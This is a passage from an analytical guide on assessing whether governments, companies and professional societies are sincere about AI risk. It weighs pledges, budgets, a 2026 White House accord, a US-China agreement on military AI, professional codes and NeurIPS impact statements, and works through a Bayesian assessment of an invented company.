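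The percentages also look better than they are, because partial compliance earns half marks. The 2025 report covers 20 pledges and eight members, which makes 160 scores. Of these, 106 were +1, 45 were 0 and nine were −1:

average score = (106 − 9) ÷ 160 = 0.61, which converts to 80%

full compliance = 106 ÷ 160 = 66%

The second figure is close to the 61% to 72% of companies that met their 2020 emissions targets, so 60% to 70% is a reasonable starting estimate for governments, at least for pledges that are fairly easy to keep. That estimate doesn't apply to promises of restraint, which the scores hardly cover. As with human rights treaties, a high score can't show that the pledge caused the conduct.

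### Money, laws, enforcement and sacrifice

Budgets and laws are better evidence than declarations. The table gives the most useful facts for four governments, with dates because they change quickly.

| | UK | US | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety body | AI Security Institute: about £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff (2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation: $10 million in its first budget (2024) | AI Office: over 125 staff, who also promote AI (2025) | AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutes: no published budget |
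| Money to promote or use AI | £2 billion over about four years | Military contracts with four developers, worth up to $800 million | Plan to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors | State investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion |
| Binding rules | Promised in 2024; no bill by the end of 2025 | 2023 order revoked in 2025; 2026 accord voluntary | AI Act in force since 2024; delays to some parts | Rules for chatbots (2023) and for labeling AI content (2025); general AI law left off the 2025 agenda |
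| Enforcement | Institute can't block a model | Penalized Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use | Fines of up to 3% of turnover for developers of general-purpose models, from August 2026 | Removed more than 3,500 AI products in a 2025 campaign |
| Price accepted | Little so far | Lost chip sales to China | Compliance costs, over industry's objections | Slower chatbot launches |

The budgets don't support an exact ranking. Britain spends about £1 on its institute for every £8 it has set aside to promote AI, but much of the larger sum pays for computers that safety researchers can also use. The American contracts pay for the military's own use of AI and run for more than a year. Still, the American institute's $10 million is very little compared with the up to $200 million the government was prepared to pay each of four developers. In 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety"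 from the institute's name, and Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had too often been a pretext for regulation.

Britain pays for an expert body whose work the public rarely sees, but it has been slow to pass the law that its governing party promised for the developers of the most powerful models. One might expect the reverse from a government that cares only about appearances. The delay is consistent with conditional concern, since a medium-sized country may doubt that it can regulate American companies alone, but it is also consistent with wanting those companies to invest.

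What a delay shows about a government's concern depends on which risks the delayed rules address. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked the European Commission to postpone the AI Act, and it refused. The rules for general-purpose models, including those meant to prevent catastrophic risks, took effect that August as planned. In November the Commission moved to delay the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. This was a retreat on discrimination and unsafe products. Critics called it a retreat from AI safety, but it is weak evidence of how worried the Commission is about catastrophe. How the Commission uses its new power to fine developers will be much better evidence.

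China has the most visible enforcement record of the four. Its regulator requires companies to register public chatbots before launch, and its 2025 campaign targeted products such as apps that fake people's faces and voices. Those rules slow companies down, but they protect public order and the Communist Party's control of information. A government could enforce them strictly even if it had no fear of losing control of AI.

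The United States gives up revenue by limiting chip sales to China, but that sacrifice leaves its motive unclear. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the limits to cover Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad. Bessent told CNBC that the most advanced chip China could buy under license was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model. These restrictions would make equal sense for a government that feared uncontrolled AI in Chinese hands and for one that only wanted to win the AI race. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

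### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed an accord on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until December 3, when the White House published the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The deadlines make the accord easier to test, but a company could meet all of them without changing much.

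| Deadline | Promise | The least that would keep it | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A new name for an existing team | Published staff numbers, and authority to delay a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | A signed contract | Access to unreleased models, and freedom to publish bad results |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A page of general goals | Dated goals that outsiders can check |
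| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Standards the company already meets | Standards that forced it to change something |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | An attempt to hold one | A decision by the committee that cost the company money or time |

Six companies each made five promises, for a total of 30. At the starting estimate of 60% to 70%, outsiders should expect the companies to keep about 20. But these promises are so easy that outsiders would learn little if the companies kept nearly all of them, while a missed deadline would count heavily against a company. Some promises require more of certain companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have had safety teams for years, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI, so a working team there would be a real change.

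The auditors matter most, and the deadline for hiring them is the easiest to misread. Stan points out that the companies must hire them by December 31 but that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could truthfully announce in January that it has an auditor and still have no audit a year later.

The accord is also evidence about the government that arranged it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the launch the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This may be a sincere view about what works. But it also let the administration announce action on AI risk while giving up almost nothing, and a company that ignores the accord faces embarrassment at most. The government can do more when it wants to. In February it threatened Anthropic with the loss of billions of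 dollars over a disagreement about military use.

The White House could follow through by publishing a list in February of who met each deadline, giving a federal agency the staff to read the audits, or refusing contracts to companies that don't comply. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to give the accord legal force. A bill that did so would be the best evidence that its concern is sincere, particularly if the companies opposed the bill.

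### An agreement that nobody wrote down

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called it one of the main achievements of the trip. Moments later he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

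Under the first of those two sentences, a person would have to approve each target a drone attacks. Under the second, a general could approve an operation in the morning and let a thousand drones choose their own targets until evening.

China's official account doesn't settle which version is right. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own appeal and doesn't mention military decisions. This probably isn't a matter of style, because the same account says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Xi had already used the phrase about human control at talks in September, as the headline of Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) shows,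 so it wasn't a concession he made in Shenzhen. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Trump and Xi may well have agreed on something, but nobody outside the talks knows what they promised. A promise constrains a government only if an audience can tell when the government has broken it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Either government could field a fully autonomous weapon next year and say, perhaps honestly, that it had never agreed not to. A government with no intention of restraining itself would accept such an agreement as readily as one that was worried about AI. Commanders generally want to control their own weapons, so both armies might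 keep people involved in major decisions even without an agreement.

The two countries did better in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their written accounts. That promise was also hard to verify, but each side could at least quote it to the other.

The two governments also managed this in September 2026, when they published statements that match almost word for word except for their names for the technology.

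Both texts, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange was due in November, so outsiders can check whether it took place, although either government could count the conversation in Shenzhen as that exchange. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the talks had not yet happened and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a good precedent for such a channel, and CSET credits it with helping the United States after the Cuban Missile Crisis. If the two governments named staff and sent a test message, that would be modest evidence that both want the AI channel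 to work.

The best evidence of sincerity about the military agreement would be a change in each army's own rules. A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. If the United States rewrote the directive to require a person's approval for every major operation, its officers would have a clear rule to follow, and China could cite the text if they broke it.

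### How a state could show restraint to a rival

Whether humans control weapons is a small part of what rivals worry about. According to Patell and Guest, a rival that expects the United States to gain an overwhelming lead in AI might attack first to prevent it. The United States could reduce that risk by convincing its rivals that it would hold back.

A government is hard to assess for two reasons. First, a country made much stronger by AI might no longer care about the penalty for breaking its word. Second, intentions change, because new leaders take office and power may corrupt the ones already there, so a rival could trust the current president completely and still be afraid. Public promises to an adversary are especially weak, since American voters may not punish a president for breaking one, particularly if the country gained from it.

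Patell and Guest therefore also look at what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival even if it later wanted to. Their options range from writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for AI models, to hardware that prevents AI from having certain abilities, to technology that doesn't exist yet. Such a guarantee would survive a change of president, which a promise might not. But the rival would have to be able to inspect it, and a government would give away secrets by letting a rival inspect its most advanced military AI.

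Complete reassurance may not be necessary, though. A rival's fear depends on several uncertain things at once:

chance of being threatened = chance that AI can give such an advantage × chance that the United States gets it × chance that it would use it

Suppose a rival puts these at 50%, 50% and 40%, which multiply to 10%, and would risk a war only if the result were at least 8%. Reducing the last figure from 40% to 30% would bring the result down to 7.5%, so the United States wouldn't need to prove its good intentions beyond doubt. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Patell and Guest think restraint is more achievable when rivals are unsure whether the United States will dominate than when they are certain it will. If the rival expects to catch up, the reassurance may not have to last forever.

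Patell and Guest argue that a government's promises matter even though companies build the most powerful AI, because the government can buy what the companies build and rivals may not see much difference between them. They cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. On this view, the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose was also a signal to Beijing, whether or not Washington intended it. CSET similarly warns that governments and companies can unintentionally send contradictory signals.

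Another objection is that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that concessions would serve its own interest, because a war with a country of similar strength would be terrible even for the winner. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war. This answers the charge of weakness, but a government that holds back because it fears a war gives good evidence that it takes its rival seriously and much less evidence that it is worried about AI itself.

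## Assess a professional or scientific body

Professional associations and scientific societies have also warned about AI, but their sincerity is harder to test than that of developers or governments because they have less to give up. A society of computer scientists has a small budget, no models to delay and no power to pass laws. It can still show that it takes a risk seriously by changing the rules that bind its members, spending its volunteers' limited time on the problem, or taking a position its sponsors dislike. Unlike a developer, it can't excuse inaction by saying a rival would overtake it.

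### Who speaks for the members

A society can speak through its board, a committee, its leaders or a vote of its members. In computing, committees have said much more about catastrophe than boards have.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, addresses risk in its code of ethics. *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (Wright, 2007) quotes the 1992 version, which required members to evaluate computer systems thoroughly, "including analysis of possible risks". ACM's council adopted the current version in 2018, adding that professionals who can't reliably predict a system's future risks should reassess it often or not deploy it. A strict reading could rule out many frontier model releases. But there is no well-known case of ACM disciplining a member over such a release, and people can build AI without belonging to ACM.

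According to *Policy Positions* (2026) from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), its main board approves worldwide positions, and smaller units may speak within their own field or region if they don't contradict those positions. In November 2023, the board of IEEE-USA, its American unit, adopted *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which recommends audits, legal liability for harm and more investment to keep the country competitive. It mentions loss of life but not human extinction or AGI.

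IEEE's *Related Initiatives & Committees* describes such positions as "a consensus viewpoint" of the organization's nearly 150,000 American members. The 2023 statement claims only to give the judgment of "a group of U.S. IEEE members" with relevant expertise. Volunteer committees at IEEE-USA prepare or review each position before the board approves it, so a position can pass without most members seeing it.

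Other IEEE volunteers had gone much further in December 2016, when an IEEE initiative published draft guidelines with a chapter on AGI and superintelligence. The chapter warned that unintended behavior becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. It recommended that developers set up review boards and decide in advance which events, such as rapid self-improvement, would trigger a special review. The second draft, which Explore AI Ethics (2017) outlines, kept the chapter. The first full edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, in 2019, left it out "for timing reasons" because IEEE had not yet reviewed and accepted it.

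IEEE's explanation for leaving out the chapter may be true, even if the omission looks like an attempt to bury something embarrassing, because the same edition left out a chapter on virtual and mixed reality for the same reason. The chapter is good evidence of what the committee's leaders believed but weak evidence of what IEEE believed, since those leaders, Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which both already worked on these risks.

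The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, has changed its tone over time. In 2008 its president set up a panel partly, by AAAI's account, to respond to fears that people could lose control of AI. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about a large-scale loss of control. Panel members wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, but one group also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. The members were probably sincere, although a research field also has reason to calm people who might turn against it.

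In April 2023, 19 current, past and incoming presidents of AAAI signed a letter about managing AI's risks. Seven of them had served on the earlier panel. The signatories listed errors, bias, threats to privacy, misuse and effects on jobs, and urged AAAI to do more on safety, but they did not mention losing control of AI. According to a note under their names, the letter gives their own views, not the association's.

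The strongest language came in March 2025, in a report by a panel under AAAI's outgoing president. Its chapter on ethics and safety says that "we currently lack technical and regulatory mechanisms" to deal with AI's risks, and it sets out the argument that machines could take control (AAAI, 2025). Stuart Russell, who has warned about this for years, co-chaired the chapter. AAAI's leaders must have known his views when they involved him, so the choice is modest evidence about them too.

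AAAI also surveyed researchers for the report, which gives outsiders a rare look at opinion beyond the leadership. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. Given a choice, 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Of those who answered a question about the most pressing ethical challenges, 75% chose misinformation and 59% chose privacy. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that 76% doubted that scaling up the methods of the time would produce general intelligence. Many respondents may therefore have thought the worst dangers were distant, and progress since may have changed their minds. They also chose to take part, so they may not be typical of AAAI's members.

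AAAI has given some of its limited time to AI risk. Its presidential panel covered 17 topics, and AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) reports that panel members devoted the first of their follow-up video discussions to AGI. AAAI's 2025 conference also had a special track on AI alignment. A track takes reviewers and program space away from other subjects, so it is better evidence of concern than a letter.

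Outside computing, the Federation of American Scientists has been more direct. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded it in 1945. In September 2025 it held a forum at the US Capitol with the Future of Life Institute, then published *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), which includes policy options. It published *Converging Risks* (2026), on AI and global security, in May. That is a lot of attention for one organization, but the federation's whole purpose is to reduce catastrophic threats, so a new warning fits its mission and requires little sacrifice. It also now calls itself a think tank, and its reports don't show what American scientists in general believe.

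### Whether a code changes what members do

A code of ethics is a professional society's most official statement, but it reduces risk only if members act on it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). Participants imagined they had just joined a company as its lead developer. The researchers told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

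Everyone then responded to 11 situations, most of them based on real dilemmas that developers had described online. For each, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. In one situation, they could download data to a personal hard drive and continue working at home, or stay late at the office. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any situation, for students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers counted only students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page that linked to it.

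The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The groups had 49 and 56 professionals, and if opinion were evenly divided, a simple test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it were about 27 percentage points or more. In one intellectual property case, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, versus 50% of the others. That gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, but it might have been real. McNamara and colleagues also measured only what people said they would do, and none of the situations involved a catastrophe.

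The study adapted a 1998 experiment, which found that corporate codes had no significant effect on business students. Results from other fields are mixed, and several earlier studies found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code. No well-known replication of the ACM experiment has appeared since 2018. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites it alongside several other studies to argue that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) adds that such codes often give little practical guidance, which lets organizations use ethical language to deflect criticism.

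A side result may be more useful to a society that wants to influence its members. One of the situations resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated on emissions tests. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterward had been willing to write the cheating software, while the other students were significantly more willing. Students who follow the news may already be more careful, but teaching members about real disasters could work better than handing out a code of ethics.

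The experiment doesn't show that ACM's leaders are insincere. In an NC State release (2018), Murphy-Hill called keeping the code up to date "an admirable thing for ACM to do". But if a society learns that its code has little effect and still relies on the code alone, outsiders should doubt how much it cares about the outcome.

### The impact statements at NeurIPS

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has more power over researchers than a code does, because their careers depend partly on publishing there. In 2020 it required every submitted paper to include a section on the work's possible good and bad effects on society. Reviewers could also refer a paper to a team of ethics experts.

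*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the sections from all 1,898 accepted papers. The sections averaged 169 words and ranged from just "Not applicable" to 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which NeurIPS allowed if the authors thought the question did not apply to their work.

| Subject area | Papers that opted out | Average length |
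|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 10% | 169 words |

The rule clearly changed what researchers wrote. Three-quarters of theory papers discussed their impact, even though their authors could have declined. Some authors investigated the ethical problems thoroughly. Common themes included privacy, fairness, robustness and safety.

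It is less clear how honestly they wrote. Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors had reason to play down the harms and little reason to think deeply about them. NeurIPS accepted papers with two-word statements, so authors evidently risked little by answering carelessly. The guidance was also limited. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) reports that authors were confused about how the conference would assess their statements and would have liked examples.

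NeurIPS dropped the separate section after one year. The organizers of the 2021 conference had surveyed authors, consulted other researchers, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They introduced a checklist that includes the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" In the accompanying guidance, they suggested that authors should discuss such impacts but let them decide how.

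This looks like learning as well as retreat. The checklist requires less writing, but its questions are directly about harm, so authors can't answer them by praising their own work. Although 39% of the 2020 papers had at least one author from industry and 13% had one from Google, the statements don't support the suspicion that companies pushed for the change. Papers written entirely by industry researchers opted out slightly less often than purely academic ones (7% compared with 11%), although the 7% represents only eight papers.

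NeurIPS accepted criticism and extra work for its reviewers when it required researchers to think about harm, which is better evidence of concern than a statement of principles. But the rule covered every kind of social impact, so it is only weak evidence that the organizers feared a catastrophe.

### Letters that members sign for themselves

Many of the best-known warnings from scientists are open letters, whose signers speak only for themselves. The professors who signed the MisAnthropic Statement, for example, did not commit their universities or professional societies to anything.

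More public letters about AI appeared in the summer of 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that a group of economists had called for stronger AI regulation, and that large technology companies had urged the government not to ban open-source models. On July 28, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of that day's list, posted by akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anonymous signers risk less, so their signatures are weaker evidence of strong concern, but their caution suggests that some employees expected trouble for speaking openly.

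An outsider who uses a letter as evidence about an institution needs to know how many people could have signed it. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, so even if every signer had worked there, they would have made up only about a fifth of its staff. The rest may have disagreed or never seen the letter. A society's ballot of all its members, with the turnout published, would be much better evidence of what they believe.

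### Pressures to stay silent and to speak

A society may say nothing about catastrophic risk even if most of its members are worried. The American Economic Association's founding rules forbid it to commit its members to a position on practical economic questions, so economists who want to regulate AI have to say so as individuals. Other societies have no such rule but fear losing members who disagree. A society that waits for agreement will usually publish a text mild enough for everyone to accept.

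AI researchers also have a historical reason for caution. The 2025 AAAI panel report explains that the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and that researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. Warnings of human extinction sounded like the same mistake, so a researcher could find the danger plausible and still think it unprofessional to discuss.

Societies also face financial pressure from technology companies, which sponsor conferences, employ many of the members and supply computing power that universities can't afford. The AAAI panel asked whether partnerships between universities and industry would create too large a conflict of interest. Three of the presidents who signed the 2023 letter worked at IBM, Microsoft and JPMorgan, though that doesn't show that their employers influenced its wording. A society can resist such pressure. In March 2021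 an ACM conference on fairness and accountability suspended Google's sponsorship after the company had parted with both leaders of its AI ethics team. Few societies have given up a sponsor's money over AI, as this conference did, although the dispute was not about catastrophic risk.

Because of these pressures, silence is only weak evidence of disbelief. Suppose 70% of worried societies would say nothing about catastrophic AI risk, as would 90% of unworried ones:

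likelihood ratio = 0.70 ÷ 0.90 = 0.78

If a society has said nothing about AI risk, an outsider who thought there was a 50% chance it was worried should lower that only to about 44%. These percentages are invented. Silence would be stronger evidence if the society regularly took positions on other controversial technologies.

Other pressures encourage a society to speak. A warning can bring press coverage, new members and grants from donors who share the concern. It can also bring business. IEEE develops technical standards, and its AI ethics initiative inspired a certification program. When IEEE-USA asks the government to require that standards come from a "market-driven consensus-based development process", it is recommending the kind of work IEEE does. The advice may still be good, since engineers know how to write standards. IEEE would give more convincing evidence of concern if it refused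 to certify systems that its own experts considered unsafe, even if it lost the fees.

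## Combine the evidence: a worked assessment

A professional society's silence barely changes the odds that it is worried, and most other single pieces of evidence about an institution are almost as weak, so an assessor usually has to combine several. The example below uses Bayes' rule to do this for an invented AI company. The inputs are illustrative. The evidence resembles events at Anthropic, but the result is not an estimate of Anthropic's sincerity.

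### An invented company

The assessor assumes that exactly one of three explanations is true: unconditional concern, conditional concern, or reputational signaling, which here includes regulatory capture and hype.

The assessor knows three facts about the company: it scored high on an index of how much AI developers disclose, it dropped its promise of a unilateral pause in development, and it refused a government contract on principle. For each fact, the assessor estimates how probable it would be if the company's concern about AI risk were sincere, and how probable it would be if that concern were reputational signaling.

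| | Unconditional concern | Conditional concern | Reputational signaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| High disclosure score | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Dropped pause promise | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Refused contract | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Product of the column | 0.01575 | 0.05040 | 0.01000 |
| Final probability | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.13 |

The 0.15 means that the assessor would expect only 15% of unconditionally concerned companies to drop such a promise. To get the final probabilities, the assessor multiplies down each column and divides by the sum of the three products:

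0.25 × 0.70 × 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.01575

0.35 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.05040

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.01000

0.01575 + 0.05040 + 0.01000 = 0.07615

Conditional concern, for example, gets 0.05040 ÷ 0.07615, or about 0.66.

The disclosure score barely changed the probabilities, because all three kinds of company would quite often get a high score. The dropped promise cut the probability of unconditional concern from 30% to 10% but hardly helped to distinguish between the other two explanations. The refusal then cut the probability of reputational signaling from 40% to 13%.

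Suppose the company could predict that the public would applaud the refusal. Applause makes the refusal easier for an insincere company to copy, so the assessor raises the probability of a refusal under reputational signaling from 0.1 to 0.3. That column's product becomes 0.03, and the final probabilities become about 0.16, 0.52 and 0.31. Reputational signaling is now more than twice as likely as before, so the assessor should find out what the company knew about public opinion when it refused, instead of spending time refining the disclosure score.

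### How far to trust the result

Assigning probabilities can seem out of place in a judgment about motives. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, a guide to weighing rival explanations of political events, acknowledge that nobody has a clear procedure for turning interviews and documents into exact probabilities. They warn that numbers may only hide the vagueness of a verbal judgment, especially when the evidence points in different directions. They see more value in using numbers to find where two people disagree. *Understanding Bayesianism* responds to other doubts about the method, including whether it can handle more than two explanations, and presents a more optimistic view of it.

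They suggest repeating the calculation with different starting probabilities. Each cell in this table gives unconditional concern, conditional concern and reputational signaling, in that order.

| Starting probabilities | Refusal not predictably popular | Refusal predictably popular |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 35%, 40% | 21%, 66%, 13% | 16%, 52%, 31% |
| Equal | 27%, 62%, 11% | 22%, 51%, 27% |
| Skeptical: 10%, 20%, 70% | 12%, 55%, 33% | 7%, 33%, 60% |

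Conditional concern is the best explanation in five of the six cases. A skeptic who also thinks the refusal was predictably popular would still favor reputational signaling, and the evidence doesn't show that they are unreasonable.

Fairfield and Charman also recommend measuring the strength of evidence in decibels, as engineers do with sound:

decibels = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30, which they suggest as the level for decisive evidence. The refused contract adds 6 decibels in favor of conditional concern over reputational signaling, or just over 1 if the refusal was predictably popular. All three facts together add less than 8 decibels. An assessor who reports "66%" for this company should therefore say that one more piece of strong evidence could overturn it.

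### Counting the same documents twice

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one accounts for the evidence already counted. Suppose four more indexes are based on the same company documents and also give the company high scores. These scores add nothing new about the company, but an assessor who treated all five as independent would raise the probability of unconditional concern from 21% to 35% and lower that of reputational signaling from 13% to 6%.

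The correct figure for each extra score is its probability given both the explanation and the first score. If a second index relies on the same documents as the first, a high first score makes a high second score almost certain under all three explanations, so the second score should barely change the estimate.

Real indexes overlap. The Future of Life Institute used material from SaferAI and a record of safety research kept by another project, AI Lab Watch.

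In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann found experimentally that many people treat related reports as independent, so repeated stories influence them too much. Most participants had the mathematical skill to avoid the mistake. Drawing their attention to the independent information underlying the reports had a large effect on their beliefs.

An assessor can trace every item back to the document or person it came from, then merge items with the same origin. Fairfield and Charman did this in a case study of a 2005 tax reform in Chile. A former president and a finance ministry official had told the same story about why the opposition gave in. The two had probably discussed it with each other, so Fairfield and Charman counted their interviews as one piece of evidence.

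### Judging belief by adequacy

Reviewers for the institute's index called even the more constructive efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". A company can take the danger seriously and still fail at a hard problem, so this criticism doesn't show that the companies are insincere.

Suppose the invented company got a D for its plans, and the probability of such a grade is 0.8 under either kind of concern and 0.9 under reputational signaling. The grade would raise the probability of reputational signaling only from 13% to about 15%, though it could still be an excellent reason to regulate the company.

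A bad grade is stronger evidence about what a company believes when the company could easily have done better. For example, failing to publish a whistleblower policy, which takes almost no money or effort, reveals more than failing to solve alignment, which reveals little.

### Treating every act as confirmation

Someone who already trusts the company may see the dropped promise as honesty and the refused contract as courage, while someone who distrusts it may see the dropped promise as proof of insincerity and the refused contract as marketing. Neither has learned anything from the evidence, because each would have explained the opposite conduct to fit the same view.

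The assessor can avoid this by also calculating the results for what the company might have done instead. If 10% of reputational companies would refuse the contract, 90% would accept it. If the invented company had accepted, the results would have been about 6% for unconditional concern, 43% for conditional concern and 51% for reputational signaling.

Before learning the company's decision, the assessor thought reputational signaling was 40% likely and, from the figures in the table, expected a refusal with a probability of about 30%. The two possible results have to average out to the earlier estimate:

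0.30 × 13% + 0.70 × 51% = 40%

An assessor can't consistently expect an event to support their view however it turns out. If refusing would have raised their trust, accepting must lower it. The easiest safeguard is to write down the probabilities before the company decides. For past events, Fairfield and Charman advise imagining that each explanation is true in turn and asking how surprising the evidence would then be.

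### Companies learn which indicators people watch

The Future of Life Institute publishes its indicators, and 35 of the 37 in its Summer 2026 index came from the previous edition. One of them records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. A company can therefore prepare for the next edition, which makes a high score weaker evidence of what it believes. In the worked example, if reputational companies learned to get high scores as often as concerned ones, the assessor could not use the disclosure score to distinguish between them.

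The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI developers disclose, shows how companies respond when they know the scoring criteria. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) used the same 100 published indicators as six months earlier, but this time invited companies to submit reports. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so the improvement was real, but it varied widely, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining one.

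The next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), introduced 55 new indicators and kept only nine unchanged. The average score fell to about 41. The drop doesn't prove the earlier scores were hollow, because the criteria had changed, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes, and fewer companies took part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle, which led the researchers to suspect that large companies try to avoid a low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

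**Unannounced checks.** Air pollution data give clearer evidence of what happens when people know when they will be checked. Many US monitoring sites measure particle pollution only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare those days with other days. Pollution near the sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit. Sites that measured pollution every day showed no such gap.

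The agency's inspector general has since reported a similar pattern, finding that soot was about 9% higher when monitors that sample every third day were offline, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026). Some local governments also seem to choose when their monitors run. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters that appeared to skip measurements when officials forecast bad air.

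An AI developer that knows when evaluators are coming could likewise take more care that week, so evaluators should pick dates, training runs and records at random. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes random checks of the records behind safety research, whether or not the results are controversial. More frequent checks make it riskier for a company to fake a record. The paper also proposes that research groups log everything they withhold, with the reason and a date for reconsidering.

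**Audits are more credible when the company doesn't control them.** An auditor can examine evidence that no index covers, but has a reason to be lenient if the company can replace them next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Under that system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit.

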